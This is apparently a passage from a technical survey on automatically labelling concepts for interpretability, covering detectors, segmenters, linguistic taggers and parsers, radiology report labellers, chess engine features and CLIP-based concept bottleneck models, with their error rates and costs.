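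The threshold of 0.04 hides this problem because a perfect unit still passes easily with 0.23. The number of matched units can look healthy even though the scores can't distinguish an excellent unit from a mediocre one. The airplane unit illustrates how little a score reveals. The quantity 1 − IoU behaves like a distance and obeys the triangle inequality, which gives

$$\mathrm{IoU}(M_k, T_c) \le 1 - \left|\mathrm{IoU}(M_k, L_c) - \mathrm{IoU}(T_c, L_c)\right|$$

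If the airplane masks were as accurate as the average object mask, the unit's true IoU could be as high as 1 − |0.090 − 0.234| = 0.86. It could also be zero, if the unit overlapped the masks only where they were wrong. For a concept on which the labeller's IoU is below 0.04, even a unit that detected the concept perfectly would not count as a match.

### Checking units by removing them

Bau and colleagues therefore needed evidence that did not depend on the masks. They tested the airplane unit on ImageNet, which has human labels for whole pictures. A threshold on the unit's peak activation separated airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 85.6%. This is very good for a unit with an IoU of 0.09, though finding which pictures contain an airplane is easier than outlining the airplane.

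They also removed units by setting their output to zero, without retraining the network. For each scene class, they ranked the units in the last convolutional layer by how much accuracy fell when they removed each one alone. The four most important units for "ski resort" were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree.

| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Choosing among 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
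|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held across all 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. So the classifier depends on a few units for each class. The experiment can't confirm that those units are named correctly, since removing a unit has the same effect whatever its name. The names are plausible for ski resorts, and units that were important to many classes also tended to have higher IoU scores, but both observations rely on the segmentation network.

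The same approach can test whether a unit produces a concept. In a network that generates pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units that best matched "tree", and the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. Activating "door" units added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky. A segmentation network counted the new door pixels, but it had learned from photographs, which don't show doors in the sky, so it could conceivably have missed a door there. The published examples include one picture where activating the door units on a tree visibly added nothing.

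### Labels from phrases and from regions

An open-vocabulary detector accepts a phrase such as "short pointed beak", which a network with 335 object classes can't label, and returns boxes around the regions that match it. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) used one such detector, Grounding DINO, to train a concept bottleneck model without human concept labels.

Srivastava and colleagues use a language model to list visual concepts for each class, such as a beak shape for a bird species. An object detector then searches each training picture for the concepts listed for its class. They keep the detector's boxes with a confidence above 0.15 and drop any concept with no boxes left in the dataset. This should remove concepts that nobody can see in a picture, such as "loud music", which an earlier method had used. The remaining boxes provide the yes-or-no labels for training the concept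 layer. Some training examples are crops around a single box, labelled only with that box's concept.

Searching a picture only for the features listed for its class prevents many false detections but makes the labels depend on the class. If the list for "restaurant" lacks "stove", a restaurant photograph with a visible stove gets the label "no stove". The model then learns to associate stoves with certain classes, much as CUB's majority vote ties wing colour to the species. When Grounding DINO's labels were compared with CUB's human labels, its main error was marking absent concepts as present.

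The final layer of VLG-CBM uses about five concepts per class, few enough for a person to inspect. On CUB, it classified 75.8% of the birds correctly, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary network. This accuracy is weak evidence that the concept labels are right, because a layer of random, untrained "concepts" reached 68.9% with the same limit on concepts per class. Changing the confidence threshold also changed the labels but had little effect on accuracy. Crowd workers compared the explanations with those of an earlier method on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference, and the average score was 3.33 in favour of VLG-CBM.

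*DCBM* (data-efficient concept bottleneck models), by Prasse, Knab and colleagues (2024), starts from image regions instead of phrases. A segmentation or detection network proposes regions in a sample of training pictures. The method crops these regions, turns each crop into a vector with a vision-language model, and groups similar vectors. The centre of each group becomes a concept, and a picture's concept scores measure how similar it is to each centre. The method can then name each concept with the phrase whose vector is closest to its centre. It needs no vocabulary in advance and suits unusual datasets, but a group of similar crops may not correspond to one concept. For example, a group might combine stoves, dishwashers and other shiny appliances.

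### Rare and fine-grained concepts

SAM 3 is an open-vocabulary model that takes a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", and precisely outlines every matching object in a picture. It multiplies a separate score for each candidate region by a single score for whether the concept is present anywhere in the picture, and this presence score matters most for concept labels.

Carion and colleagues report that SAM 3 achieved a combined score of 54.1 on a benchmark with a wide range of phrases, compared with an estimated 72.8 for people. Part of this score is the Matthews correlation, which measures agreement on whether the concept is present, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. SAM 3 reached 0.82 and people 0.94. In smaller training runs, adding 30 phrases per picture for plausible but absent concepts raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.68 and hardly changed the quality of the masks.

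Results are much worse for specialised vocabularies. SAM 3's mean IoU was 65.2% on street scenes but 13.8% on a version of ADE20K with 847 categories. On RF100-VL, which covers many specialised domains, it scored an average precision of 15.2 for boxes when given only the category names, slightly below the 15.7 of a version of Grounding DINO. Fine-tuning on ten examples raised SAM 3's score to 36.5 and Grounding DINO's to 33.7. A few human labels can therefore help considerably in a new domain, although SAM 3's score was still far below the 56.4 it achieved on everyday objects in COCO.

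Most of these errors appear to come from naming objects rather than outlining them. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *TAG*, report that SAM 3 outlined a cushion with an IoU of 93.2% but labelled it a pillow. In another picture, its confidence in a visible vehicle fell below the threshold, so the vehicle was labelled as background. When the researchers kept SAM 3's masks but corrected the categories, mean IoU on ADE20K rose by 47.2 percentage points. When they supplied perfect outlines but kept SAM 3's category scores, the result got worse. Naming errors are a problem for concept labels, which need the right name and often don't need an outline.

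Zhu and colleagues reduced the problem by training 3.1 million additional parameters on labels that recorded only which categories each picture contained. Across three benchmarks, mean IoU rose by 20.8 points with human labels and 16.8 points with labels from a multimodal language model.

The choice of concepts in a rare-concept benchmark can determine the result. *ConceptSeg-R1* (2026) includes 2,537 fine-grained classes and 26 "ultra rare" ones from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. The ultra-rare classes are the 1% on which SAM 3 had the lowest confidence, and each has two pictures. SAM 3 would almost inevitably score low on them, and that score would be weak evidence about species that are rare in nature.

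### Predicting an image captioner's failures

A detector's mistakes can sometimes be useful. *Towards Accountable AI* (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018) presented Pandora, a method for explaining when a system fails, and applied it to a photo-captioning system with three components. A visual detector listed words for the picture, a language model wrote 500 possible captions from those words without seeing the picture, and a third component chose the best one. Crowd workers judged 1,000 captions and found 57.8% satisfactory.

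Pandora described each picture twice, once with the words from the captioner's own detector and once with a list that crowd workers had corrected. The corrections came from an earlier study of the same captioner, *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016). For each type of description, Pandora grouped the pictures by topic and fitted a decision tree to each group to predict whether people would accept the caption. It also fitted a single tree to all the pictures for comparison.

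| Description of the picture | Separate tree for each topic | Single tree |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's words | 78.6% | 62.8% |
| Words corrected by people | 75.6% | 59.7% |

The detector's words predicted failure slightly better than the human descriptions, but with 1,000 pictures, a difference of three percentage points could be chance. Nushi and colleagues claim only that the automatic descriptions were at least as accurate as the human ones. Always predicting "satisfactory" would be right 57.8% of the time, so the single trees learned little. The trees for separate topics did better partly because some topics were easy to predict. For example, people accepted every caption in the human-labelled "vegetables" group, so a tree could predict success there without any information about the pictures. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) notes that the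 method depends on grouping failures meaningfully.

The detector reported a cat in 20% of the pictures, although only 3.8% contained one, so at least four out of five detections were false. These false detections were among the best predictors of failure. The detector supplied the words for the caption, so a falsely detected cat could easily end up in it. A separate detector with the same accuracy would not supply those words and might well be worse at predicting failure.

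It is more accurate to say that the captioner has trouble when its detector reports a cat than that it has trouble with cats, because the detector's words may not describe the picture. The "baseball" topic shows the same difference, since people accepted 80% of the captions when the grouping used human words and 62.8% when it used the detector's words. The human words are therefore better for explaining which kinds of scene cause trouble, while the detector's words are useful for warning that a particular caption may be wrong. The human list was not fully independent, because workers edited the detector's list and included only words worth mentioning in a caption.

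### Common errors and their causes

Shrinking an image can make small objects too small for the network to recognise. Xiao and colleagues shrink each picture until its shorter side is 450 pixels, and the finest grid in their network has one cell for every four pixels in each direction. If a photograph's shorter side is 3,000 pixels, a stove knob 50 pixels wide shrinks to under eight pixels and spans about two cells. Partly hidden objects cause a different problem. When a person blocks part of a stove, the labeller and the human annotator may disagree about whether the stove counts as present. Carion and colleagues allow for such ambiguity by comparing SAM 3 with three expert annotations and using the most favourable one. An explanation has to use one definition of what counts as present, so its labels could be less accurate than the benchmark suggests.

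A detector that is accurate on ordinary photographs may be less accurate on other kinds of image. *Taming SAM3 in the Wild* (2026) shows SAM 3 marking regions that do not contain the requested concept, in both aerial pictures and everyday scenes, and attributes these errors to differences between the images and the model's training data. Some of the apparent errors may come from the reference labels, because the same comparison includes masks that follow object edges more closely than the human annotations do. Anyone applying a detector to x-rays, drawings or generated pictures should therefore check it first against a hand-labelled sample.

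A labeller that lacks the right class may assign a wrong label instead of none. Xiao and colleagues excluded object classes that appeared in fewer than 50 images or covered fewer than 50,000 pixels. They also merged some materials, so "concrete" became "stone". Their object training ignored unlabelled regions, so the network was not trained to leave unfamiliar objects unlabelled. It might label a rare kitchen appliance "stove" because that is the closest available class. Open-vocabulary models accept any phrase, but this does not help if the phrase has no clear visual meaning. Carion and colleagues give "brand identity" as an example, and point out that "mouse" can mean an animal or a computer device.

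A labeller may also infer an object from the scene around it. Designers include context because it makes labels more accurate on average. Adding a summary of the whole picture to the network of Xiao and colleagues raised its mean IoU on ADE20K from 35.3% to 40.1%, and SAM 3's presence score also draws on the whole picture. But a network that has learned to associate stoves with kitchens may label a stove in a kitchen that has none. Such errors distort an explanation more than random ones do. If the classifier gives the photograph a high kitchen score because of its cabinets and sink, a false "stove" label causes the explanation to attribute some of that score to an absent stove.

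## Linguistic taggers, parsers and computed labels

Automatic labellers for text work from words and grammar. A part-of-speech tagger gives every token (a word or punctuation mark) a grammatical category. For English, the categories often come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-annotated text, whose scheme has 36 word categories, such as "past participle", and 12 for punctuation and symbols. A parser adds the grammatical links between words, for example that "soup" is the subject of "eaten". A named-entity recogniser finds names and sorts them into types such as person, place and organisation. A word list, the simplest tool, labels every occurrence of "soup" as "food", regardless of context.

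A rule then turns this output into a concept label for the sentence. For "passive voice", the rule could require a form of "be" directly followed by a past participle. This rule accepts "the soup was eaten" and rejects "the soup was cold", because "cold" is an adjective. It misses "the soup was quickly eaten", but a parser can link "was" to "eaten" across the adverb. Even people can be unsure about some sentences, such as "the restaurant was closed", which is passive only if it describes an event rather than a state.

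### How token errors add up

If a tagger is right on a share $a$ of tokens and its errors are independent, the chance that all $n$ tags in a sentence are right is $a^n$. For a 20-word sentence and an accuracy of 97%, this gives

$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$$

so 46% of such sentences contain at least one wrong tag. Real errors tend to cluster around unfamiliar words, which leaves more sentences untouched. If they always came in adjacent pairs, a sentence would have ten independent chances of an error instead of 20, and 74% of sentences would be fully correct.

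How much tagging and parsing errors matter depends on the concept. Whether a sentence is "written in the past tense" depends mainly on one verb, so a wrong tag elsewhere does no harm. The share of nouns in a long document is also fairly reliable, since some errors cancel out. Errors are more likely to affect concepts that describe the structure of a whole sentence.

Concepts of the form "contains at least one" have a different problem, which also affects object detectors with many candidate boxes. Each token is another chance for a false label, so when the concept is rare, even an accurate tagger can produce more false labels than true ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sentences contain an interjection such as "wow", and the tagger wrongly marks one token in 1,000 as an interjection. With 20 words per sentence, about 2% of the other 9,900 sentences get a false label, which is 196 false labels for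 at most 100 true ones.

### Accuracy outside newspaper text

The usual accuracy figure of 97% for part-of-speech taggers comes from newspaper articles. *Cross-Domain Evaluation of POS Taggers* (2023) tested two taggers whose reported accuracies on the Wall Street Journal were 97.24% and 97.22%. Both did somewhat worse on a fan wiki, mainly on words that had not appeared in their training data. Such words made up 12% of the wiki's tokens, compared with 3% of the newspaper's. The paper also cites a much larger drop on Twitter, to 83.29%.

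Poetry is harder still for taggers. For *Metrical Tagging in the Wild* (2021), researchers corrected the Stanford tagger's output on 50 random lines of English verse and found it was 72% accurate, so they considered the tags too unreliable for further experiments. Fifty lines is a small sample, but 72% is far below the newspaper figure.

| Text | Tags correct | 20-word sentences with every tag correct, if errors are independent |
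|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 97.2% | 57% |
| Average over 100 treebanks in 66 languages | 92.5% | 21% |
| Twitter | 83.3% | 3% |
| English poetry | 72% | 0.1% |

The figure for 66 languages comes from *Stanza* (2020), which presents a free toolkit with a tagger, a parser and a named-entity recogniser. On the same collections, its parser got both the link and its type right for only 75.7% of words. Parsers also seem to lose more accuracy than taggers when the domain changes. *Out-of-Domain Evaluation of Finnish Dependency Parsing* (2022) found larger losses in the syntactic tree than in the tags. In *All Roads Lead to UD* (2019), a parser trained on the Wall Street Journal made errors on just under 20% of tokens in other genres. At that rate, only about 1% of 20-word sentences would have a fully correct tree.

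These figures are several years old, and general-purpose language models can now do the same tagging. The dependence on domain is still a good reason to check a tagger on the text it will label. Training on a little text from the same domain also helps. Behzad and Zeldes (2020), in *A Cross-Genre Ensemble Approach to Robust Reddit Part of Speech Tagging*, found that training on small amounts of Reddit text improved tagging of Reddit posts more than training on ten times as much text from other parts of the web.

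### Probing with automatic parses

Probing tests whether a model's internal representation contains information about a concept. The analyst trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept from the representation. This requires many labelled examples, which parsers can supply cheaply.

*What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) presents ten probing tasks for sentence encoders, which are networks that turn a sentence into a list of numbers. Each task had 100,000 training sentences from a collection of books. The labels for five of the tasks came from the Stanford parser. A researcher with linguistic training then checked 200 test sentences per task by hand.

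| Concept | Parser's labels correct | Probe on an encoder trained to imitate the parser |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the syntactic tree | 84.0% | 63.8% |
| Sequence of main phrases | 84.0% | 89.6% |
| Tense of the main verb | 85.0% | 90.9% |
| Subject singular or plural | 88.0% | 95.1% |
| Object singular or plural | 86.5% | 95.1% |

Tense labels were less accurate than the token calculation would suggest. Tense depends on one verb, yet 15% of the labels were wrong, probably because the parser must also identify the main verb and the sentences come from books rather than newspapers. Tree depth labels were more accurate than one might expect, since many wrong links leave the depth unchanged.

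The last column measures agreement with the parser's labels, including the wrong ones. A probe that always gave the true answer would therefore score 88% on the number of the subject. The encoder in the table had learned to produce that parser's trees, and its probe scored 95.1%. Conneau and colleagues conclude that the encoder had learned to copy the parser's errors.

The probe must also have reproduced some of the parser's errors. The parser was wrong on 12% of sentences, and the probe disagreed with it on only 4.9%. Even if every disagreement corrected a parser error, the probe would still have repeated the parser's error on 7.1% of sentences, so its true accuracy was at most 92.9%. These numbers are rough because the hand check has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, but the gap between 12% and 4.9% is too large to be sampling error alone.

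Some encoders without this training also exceeded the parser's accuracy. On tense, an average of word vectors scored 89.1%, compared with 85.0% for the parser's labels. That difference is within the margin of error, but it could also mean that a probe can learn to predict some parser errors from the words in a sentence.

### Matching clusters to linguistic tags

Automatic tags can also name groups of words that a language model represents in similar ways. Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) introduced a method for this, ConceptX, in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*. They ran seven language models, including several versions of BERT, on news text with 25,000 different words in up to ten contexts each. A clustering algorithm sorted the representations in each layer into 1,000 clusters. A cluster matched a concept, such as "plural noun", if at least 90% of its words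 had that label.

Some labels came from spelling features, such as suffixes and capital letters. Others came from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, and LIWC, which sorts words into psychological categories. For grammatical and semantic tags, Sajjad and colleagues trained BERT-based taggers, which correctly tagged 94.9% to 96.9% of tokens in standard test sets.

Random tagging errors should have little effect here. An average cluster contains about 250 word occurrences, so a tagger that is 96.7% accurate would mislabel about eight in a cluster of pure nouns. The cluster would lose its match only if more than 25 were wrong. Systematic errors are more serious, because a cluster may group together the words that the tagger tends to mislabel. For example, a cluster of words ending in "-ing" might contain many that the tagger cannot reliably identify as verbs, nouns or adjectives.

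Between 43.6% and 72.4% of the clusters matched some concept, depending on the model. The two multilingual models had the highest match rates, largely because many of their clusters contained words that shared a fragment of spelling. Labelling words by spelling doesn't require a tagger, so the highest scores depend partly on the concepts that are easiest to label.

Tagging errors probably affect the results less than the choice of tags did. In one version of BERT, 13% of clusters matched a Penn Treebank tag. When Sajjad and colleagues merged related tags, so that all verb forms counted as "verb", the share rose to 42%. The share also depends on the model's task. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) reports that in three models applied to tagging, 83% to 87% of last-layer clusters matched a part-of-speech tag.

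Many unmatched clusters combined several concepts. One contained both countries and their adjectives, such as "Sweden" and "Swedish". Very small clusters, by contrast, can match a label that is too broad. A cluster containing only "good" and "great" matches "adjective" perfectly, although "praise" would be a better name.

Word lists can also affect which layer a concept seems to be in. Matches with WordNet and LIWC were most common in the early layers, while grammatical tags matched better in later ones. Sajjad and colleagues attribute this to the later layers' use of context, which the lists don't include. If a later layer separates the two meanings of "bank", it may match a word list less well even though it represents meaning better.

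### Rules that predict a system's errors

Computed features can also describe when a system fails. Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022) did this in *Towards Automated Error Analysis* for a system that answers questions about pictures and another that answers common-sense questions. They described each example by its words, part-of-speech tags and broader WordNet categories, so a question about an apple also counted as one about "edible fruit". For pictures, they added the output of an object detector and an automatic caption. A rule learner then searched for combinations of features that marked likely errors, and the researchers kept only rules that were right at least 60% of the time on separate examples.

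This produced 404 rules that covered 14.1% of the picture system's errors and 81 rules that covered 60.8% of the other system's. Some are easy to understand. For example, when a question began with "what time" and the detector found a clock, the picture system was wrong 90.7% of the time. It also did badly on questions about text in pictures. Gao and colleagues used 40 rules to redirect such questions to a system that could read text, which raised overall accuracy from 69.64% to 69.82%. The gain was small partly because the rules redirected only 3.86% of questions.

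The paper reports no check of whether the features were correct, and one of its examples contains an obvious mistake. One rule predicts that the picture system will fail on questions that begin "where are the" and mention clothing. It covers the question "Where are the zip ties?", most likely because WordNet lists a tie as something to wear. The rule correctly predicted an error on this question, but "clothing" is a poor explanation for it.

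Some rules for the common-sense system depend on the correct answer, such as whether it names an American state. Developers can use these rules to find a weakness, but users who do not know the answer cannot use them as a warning. Other rules revealed problems with the scoring. For example, when asked where some boys in soccer uniforms were, the picture system answered "field", which was marked wrong because the expected answer was "soccer field".

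### Labels from radiology reports

Radiologists have already written reports on many hospital x-rays, so a program can extract concept labels from the reports, and nobody has to be paid to examine the images again. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) labelled 224,316 chest x-rays for 14 observations in this way.

Their labeller searches the report's summary for phrases that radiologists had listed for each observation. It then uses a parse of the sentence and hand-written rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. It checks for "cannot exclude" before "exclude", because "cannot exclude pneumothorax" means that a collapsed lung is possible, but the rule for "exclude" would make the mention negative. Finally, it labels the observation positive if any mention is positive, and uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain.

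The parse helps determine which words a "no" applies to. In the invented sentence "No fluid, but the old rib fracture is still visible", a rule that negates the next ten words would wrongly negate the fracture. *NegBio* (2017), an earlier labeller, also follows grammatical links instead of counting a fixed number of words. Such rules depend on the language, so *German CheXpert Chest X-ray Radiology Report Labeler* (2023) had to replace the English ones with German phrases and a limit on word distance.

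Two radiologists labelled 1,000 reports from other patients to test the CheXpert labeller. The scores below are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where 1 is perfect. Precision is the share of the labeller's marks that are right.

| Observation | Finding a mention | Recognising negation | Recognising uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.762 |
| Pneumonia | 0.992 | 0.750 | 0.817 |
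| Lung opacity | 0.966 | 0.914 | 0.286 |
| All 14, pooled | 0.969 | 0.952 | 0.848 |

The labeller detected mentions almost perfectly but was less reliable at recognising uncertainty. *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025) reports that rule-based labellers of this kind recognise uncertainty only when the report contains explicit markers such as "possibly". The paper also describes a neural network that reproduces the CheXpert labeller's output with about 99.8% agreement. As with the encoder that imitated a parser, this figure measures how closely the network matches the labeller, including its mistakes.

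Even a perfect reading of the radiology report can give the wrong label for the image. The phrase "findings may represent atelectasis versus consolidation" names two possible causes of a dense area in the lung, and the labeller marks both as uncertain. Radiologists who examined the images for Irvin and colleagues often found atelectasis but no consolidation. "Heart size is stable" is also ambiguous, because an enlarged heart can be stable in size.

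Irvin and colleagues used radiologists' readings of the images for their own test set. They criticise an older dataset for testing models against labels from an automatic labeller. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) still takes its labels for both training and evaluation from keyword and negation rules.

### Exact labels and the concepts they miss

Some labels are exact by construction. Conneau and colleagues labelled sentence length by counting words, so they needed no hand check. But the count is exact only as a measure of the number of words, and a long sentence need not be wordy or hard to read. Capital letters in ConceptX are a similar case. A program can detect them without error, but more than 98% of the clusters that matched "capitalised" consisted of named entities, so "names" would probably better describe what those words share.

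Computed concepts can be much richer in chess. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied a network that had learned chess by playing against itself. They defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. Many came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that evaluates positions by combining separate scores for features such as king safety and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, including one for whether a player has both bishops.

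These functions could label positions from 100,000 recorded games without human judgement. McGrath and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict each concept from AlphaZero's activations. The probes explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's total score across positions, starting about halfway through the trained network's 20 layers.

In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such a capture because a separate search works through exchanges before the engine chooses a move. The label therefore recorded Stockfish's evaluation correctly but was a poor measure of who stood better. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the probe had picked up the threat to the queen from AlphaZero's activations. A standard accuracy score would count the disagreement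 with Stockfish as the probe's mistake.

Two exact definitions of the same concept can also lead to different conclusions. Stockfish's score for material, the value of the pieces each side has left, includes adjustments for the position. In the trained AlphaZero network, probes predicted this score best from an early layer and much less well from later ones. With a simple count of pieces instead, the difference between the two sides became easier to predict in later layers. Depending on which function they used, an analyst could conclude that AlphaZero discards information about material or that it builds it up.

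The problem is greater for concepts that involve judgement, such as "threats", because Stockfish's designers had to decide how much weight to give each threat. A low probe score could mean that AlphaZero does not represent threats, that it represents them in a way a linear probe cannot detect, or that it weights them differently from Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues note that another engine, or another version of Stockfish, would give different values, and that no grandmaster's assessment is equivalent to Stockfish's.

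## Vision-language and language models as labellers

Detectors and parsers can find concepts that have a location, such as a stove in a picture or a passive verb in a sentence. Vision-language models and language models can label concepts that have no location, such as "cosy" or "overpriced", because they accept any description in words. They can also generate the list of concepts, so a team can build a concept bottleneck model without choosing or labelling any concepts by hand.

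In Label-free CBM, a language model proposes concepts, a vision-language model scores every picture for each concept, and a simple classifier learns to predict the answer from the scores. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), who presented the method in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, were the first to build a concept bottleneck model for ImageNet. They report that the process takes only a few hours even for very large datasets.

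### Generating the vocabulary

Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, use much the same method. They ask GPT-4 for the most important features for recognising each class, and then for the things most commonly seen around it, which adds concepts that accompany the class without being part of it. For "kitchen", the first request might return "a stove" and the second "a dining table".

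Xie and colleagues then filter out concepts longer than 30 characters, concepts too similar to a class name, and concepts that no picture in the dataset matches well. Without the class-name filter, the vocabulary for "kitchen" could include "a kitchen area", and the explanation would be circular. They also leave out very broad classes such as "animal", whose typical features, like breathing, do not show in a picture.

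The recipe also works in specialised fields if a suitable scoring model exists. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies it to chest x-rays without concept labels. GPT-4o proposes the concepts, and a vision-language model trained on medical images checks them. The filter removes a concept if its similarity to a class name or another concept exceeds 0.9, or if its best match among the training images is below 0.2.

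Some strange concepts get through such filters. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) lists examples from three published vocabularies for the CUB bird photographs. Label-free CBM kept "a Mohs hardness of 10", which describes diamonds. LaBo ("language in a bottle"), another early method, kept "song is a trill". VLG-CBM kept "a loud caw" even though it checks concepts with an object detector, which must have drawn a box for the call in at least one image.

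Generated vocabularies also tend to be large. For CUB, Label-free CBM used 370 concepts, VLG-CBM 723 and LaBo at least 2,000, compared with 112 in the human vocabulary. Designers usually add a penalty that pushes most weights in the final classifier to zero, so that each answer depends on fewer concepts. *AnyBottle* (2026) instead adds concepts one at a time, choosing the one that best explains the model's current mistakes. It reports smaller vocabularies than other annotation-free methods on six image datasets and two text datasets, with accuracy close to that of an unrestricted model.

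Merging similar concepts also shortens the list. In *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) show GPT-4o a few example pictures with each class name, then merge concepts that score almost identically across the dataset. The merged concepts can be ambiguous. "A tail", from an illustration in the paper, could mean an airplane's tail in one picture and a dog's in another.

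### Scoring by similarity

Both Label-free CBM and LaBo rely on CLIP, a vision-language model from 2021. CLIP has an image encoder $E_V$ and a text encoder $E_T$, which turn pictures and phrases into vectors (embeddings) of the same length. Its training pushed the vector of a picture towards that of its caption. The score of picture $x$ for a concept with description $t_j$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

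$$c_j(x) = \frac{E_V(x) \cdot E_T(t_j)}{\lVert E_V(x) \rVert \, \lVert E_T(t_j) \rVert}$$

LaBo passes these scores straight to its final classifier. Label-free CBM instead adds a concept layer to an existing network and trains it to imitate them. For concept $j$, let $q_j$ list the concept layer's outputs on all training pictures and $P_j$ the corresponding CLIP scores, both normalised. Training maximises

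$$\text{sim}(q_j, P_j) = \frac{q_j^3 \cdot P_j^3}{\lVert q_j^3 \rVert \, \lVert P_j^3 \rVert}$$

where the cube applies to each entry. Cubing turns a value of 3 into 27 but leaves 1 unchanged, so the pictures that match a concept best have the most influence. After training, the network no longer needs CLIP.

Turning similarity scores into concept labels requires a separate threshold for each concept, because typical scores differ between concepts. A picture with a stove might score 0.27 for "a stove" and a picture without one 0.24, while both score below 0.2 for "a ladle". Choosing each threshold well requires some correct labels.

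The chest x-ray study avoids this by using a clustering algorithm to divide each concept's scores into high and low groups. The algorithm always returns two groups, even if every patient has the concept or none does. It can also mislabel many examples when a concept is rare. In the kitchen example, if the scores of photographs with and without stoves overlap heavily and form a single bell-shaped distribution, the dividing line falls near the middle. About 5,000 of the 10,000 photographs would then be labelled as having a stove, although only 500 do.

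The same calculation works for text if a text encoder encodes both the input and the concept. But similarity partly measures whether two texts share a topic, so "The food wasn't overpriced" may well score high for "overpriced food" even though the concept is absent.

### Asking a question, and the price per million labels

The alternative is to ask a model directly whether the concept is present. This gives a yes or no answer without a threshold, and a capable language model can account for negation such as "wasn't". It takes more compute because the model has to process the input again for each request.

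Providers charge by the token, a small piece of text or of an encoded picture. If a request asks about $m$ concepts, uses $t_{\text{in}}$ input tokens and $t_{\text{out}}$ output tokens, and the prices per token are $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$, then

$$\text{price per label} = \frac{t_{\text{in}}\, p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\, p_{\text{out}}}{m}$$

The table uses invented prices of $1 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens. It assumes that a picture takes 1,000 tokens, a short review 100, a single question 30, and its answer one. When a request covers 32 concepts, each concept adds ten input tokens and three output tokens.

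| Labeller | Picture, price per million labels | Review, price per million labels |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, at the rates given earlier | 4,800 dollars | 9,000–35,000 dollars |
| Model, one concept per request | 1,034 dollars | 134 dollars |
| Model, 32 concepts per request | 53 dollars | 25 dollars |

At these prices, the 3.7 million attribute judgements for CUB would cost about 3,800 dollars with one concept per request and 200 dollars with 32, compared with 17,700 dollars for crowd workers. The cost of labelling a picture depends mainly on how often the model processes it, so combining questions saves more than using a moderately cheaper model would. Combining questions may reduce accuracy, however. Crowd workers missed more concepts when they checked 32 at once, and a team should test whether its model does the same.

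Similarity scores are far cheaper still. An encoder processes each picture only once, however many concepts are scored, so 10,000 encoded pictures and 1,000 encoded phrases are enough to produce ten million scores. If a processor costs four dollars an hour and encodes 100 pictures per second, this takes under two minutes and costs about one cent per million scores. The low price helps explain why researchers kept using CLIP after more accurate models became available.

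### Three labellers compared with human labels

Most papers on these methods report how often the final answer is right. Debole and colleagues also tested the concepts. They used three datasets with existing human or known labels and gave every method the same vocabulary, so that differences in concept choice could not affect the comparison.

The first dataset, Shapes3d, contains computer-generated pictures of a single object in a room, with 42 concepts for the colours of the floor, wall and object and for the object's size and shape. The task is to recognise a red pill. The second, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict gender from 39 other concepts, such as "eyeglasses" and "smiling". The third, CUB, has 112 concepts and 200 species.

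The labellers were CLIP, the object detector Grounding DINO, and LLaVA-Phi3, a small vision-language model that answers questions. The table gives average precision and sensitivity, which the paper calls recall.

| Labeller | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

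No labeller was best on all three datasets. Grounding DINO nearly matched the human labels on birds, but most of the concepts it marked on the shapes were incorrect. LLaVA-Phi3 was best on faces and worst on shapes.

Exactly five of the 42 concepts are true of each picture in the shapes dataset, so a labeller that placed five marks at random would have a precision and sensitivity of about 0.12. LLaVA-Phi3 barely did better. Debole and colleagues helped CLIP by having it choose the best match within each group, such as the ten wall colours, but it still got only about one and a half of the five concepts right per picture. They suggest that the artificial pictures were too unlike the models' training data, since the models must have been trained on ordinary colours and shapes.

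CLIP's figures for faces and birds are probably optimistic too. Debole and colleagues turned its scores into labels by fitting a threshold for each concept, using correct labels from part of the test set, which a team without human labels could not do. The figures are also macro averages, which in common software give equal weight to the presence and absence of a concept. If that applies here, guessing would achieve about 0.5, and CLIP's 0.53 and 0.58 on birds would be close to chance.

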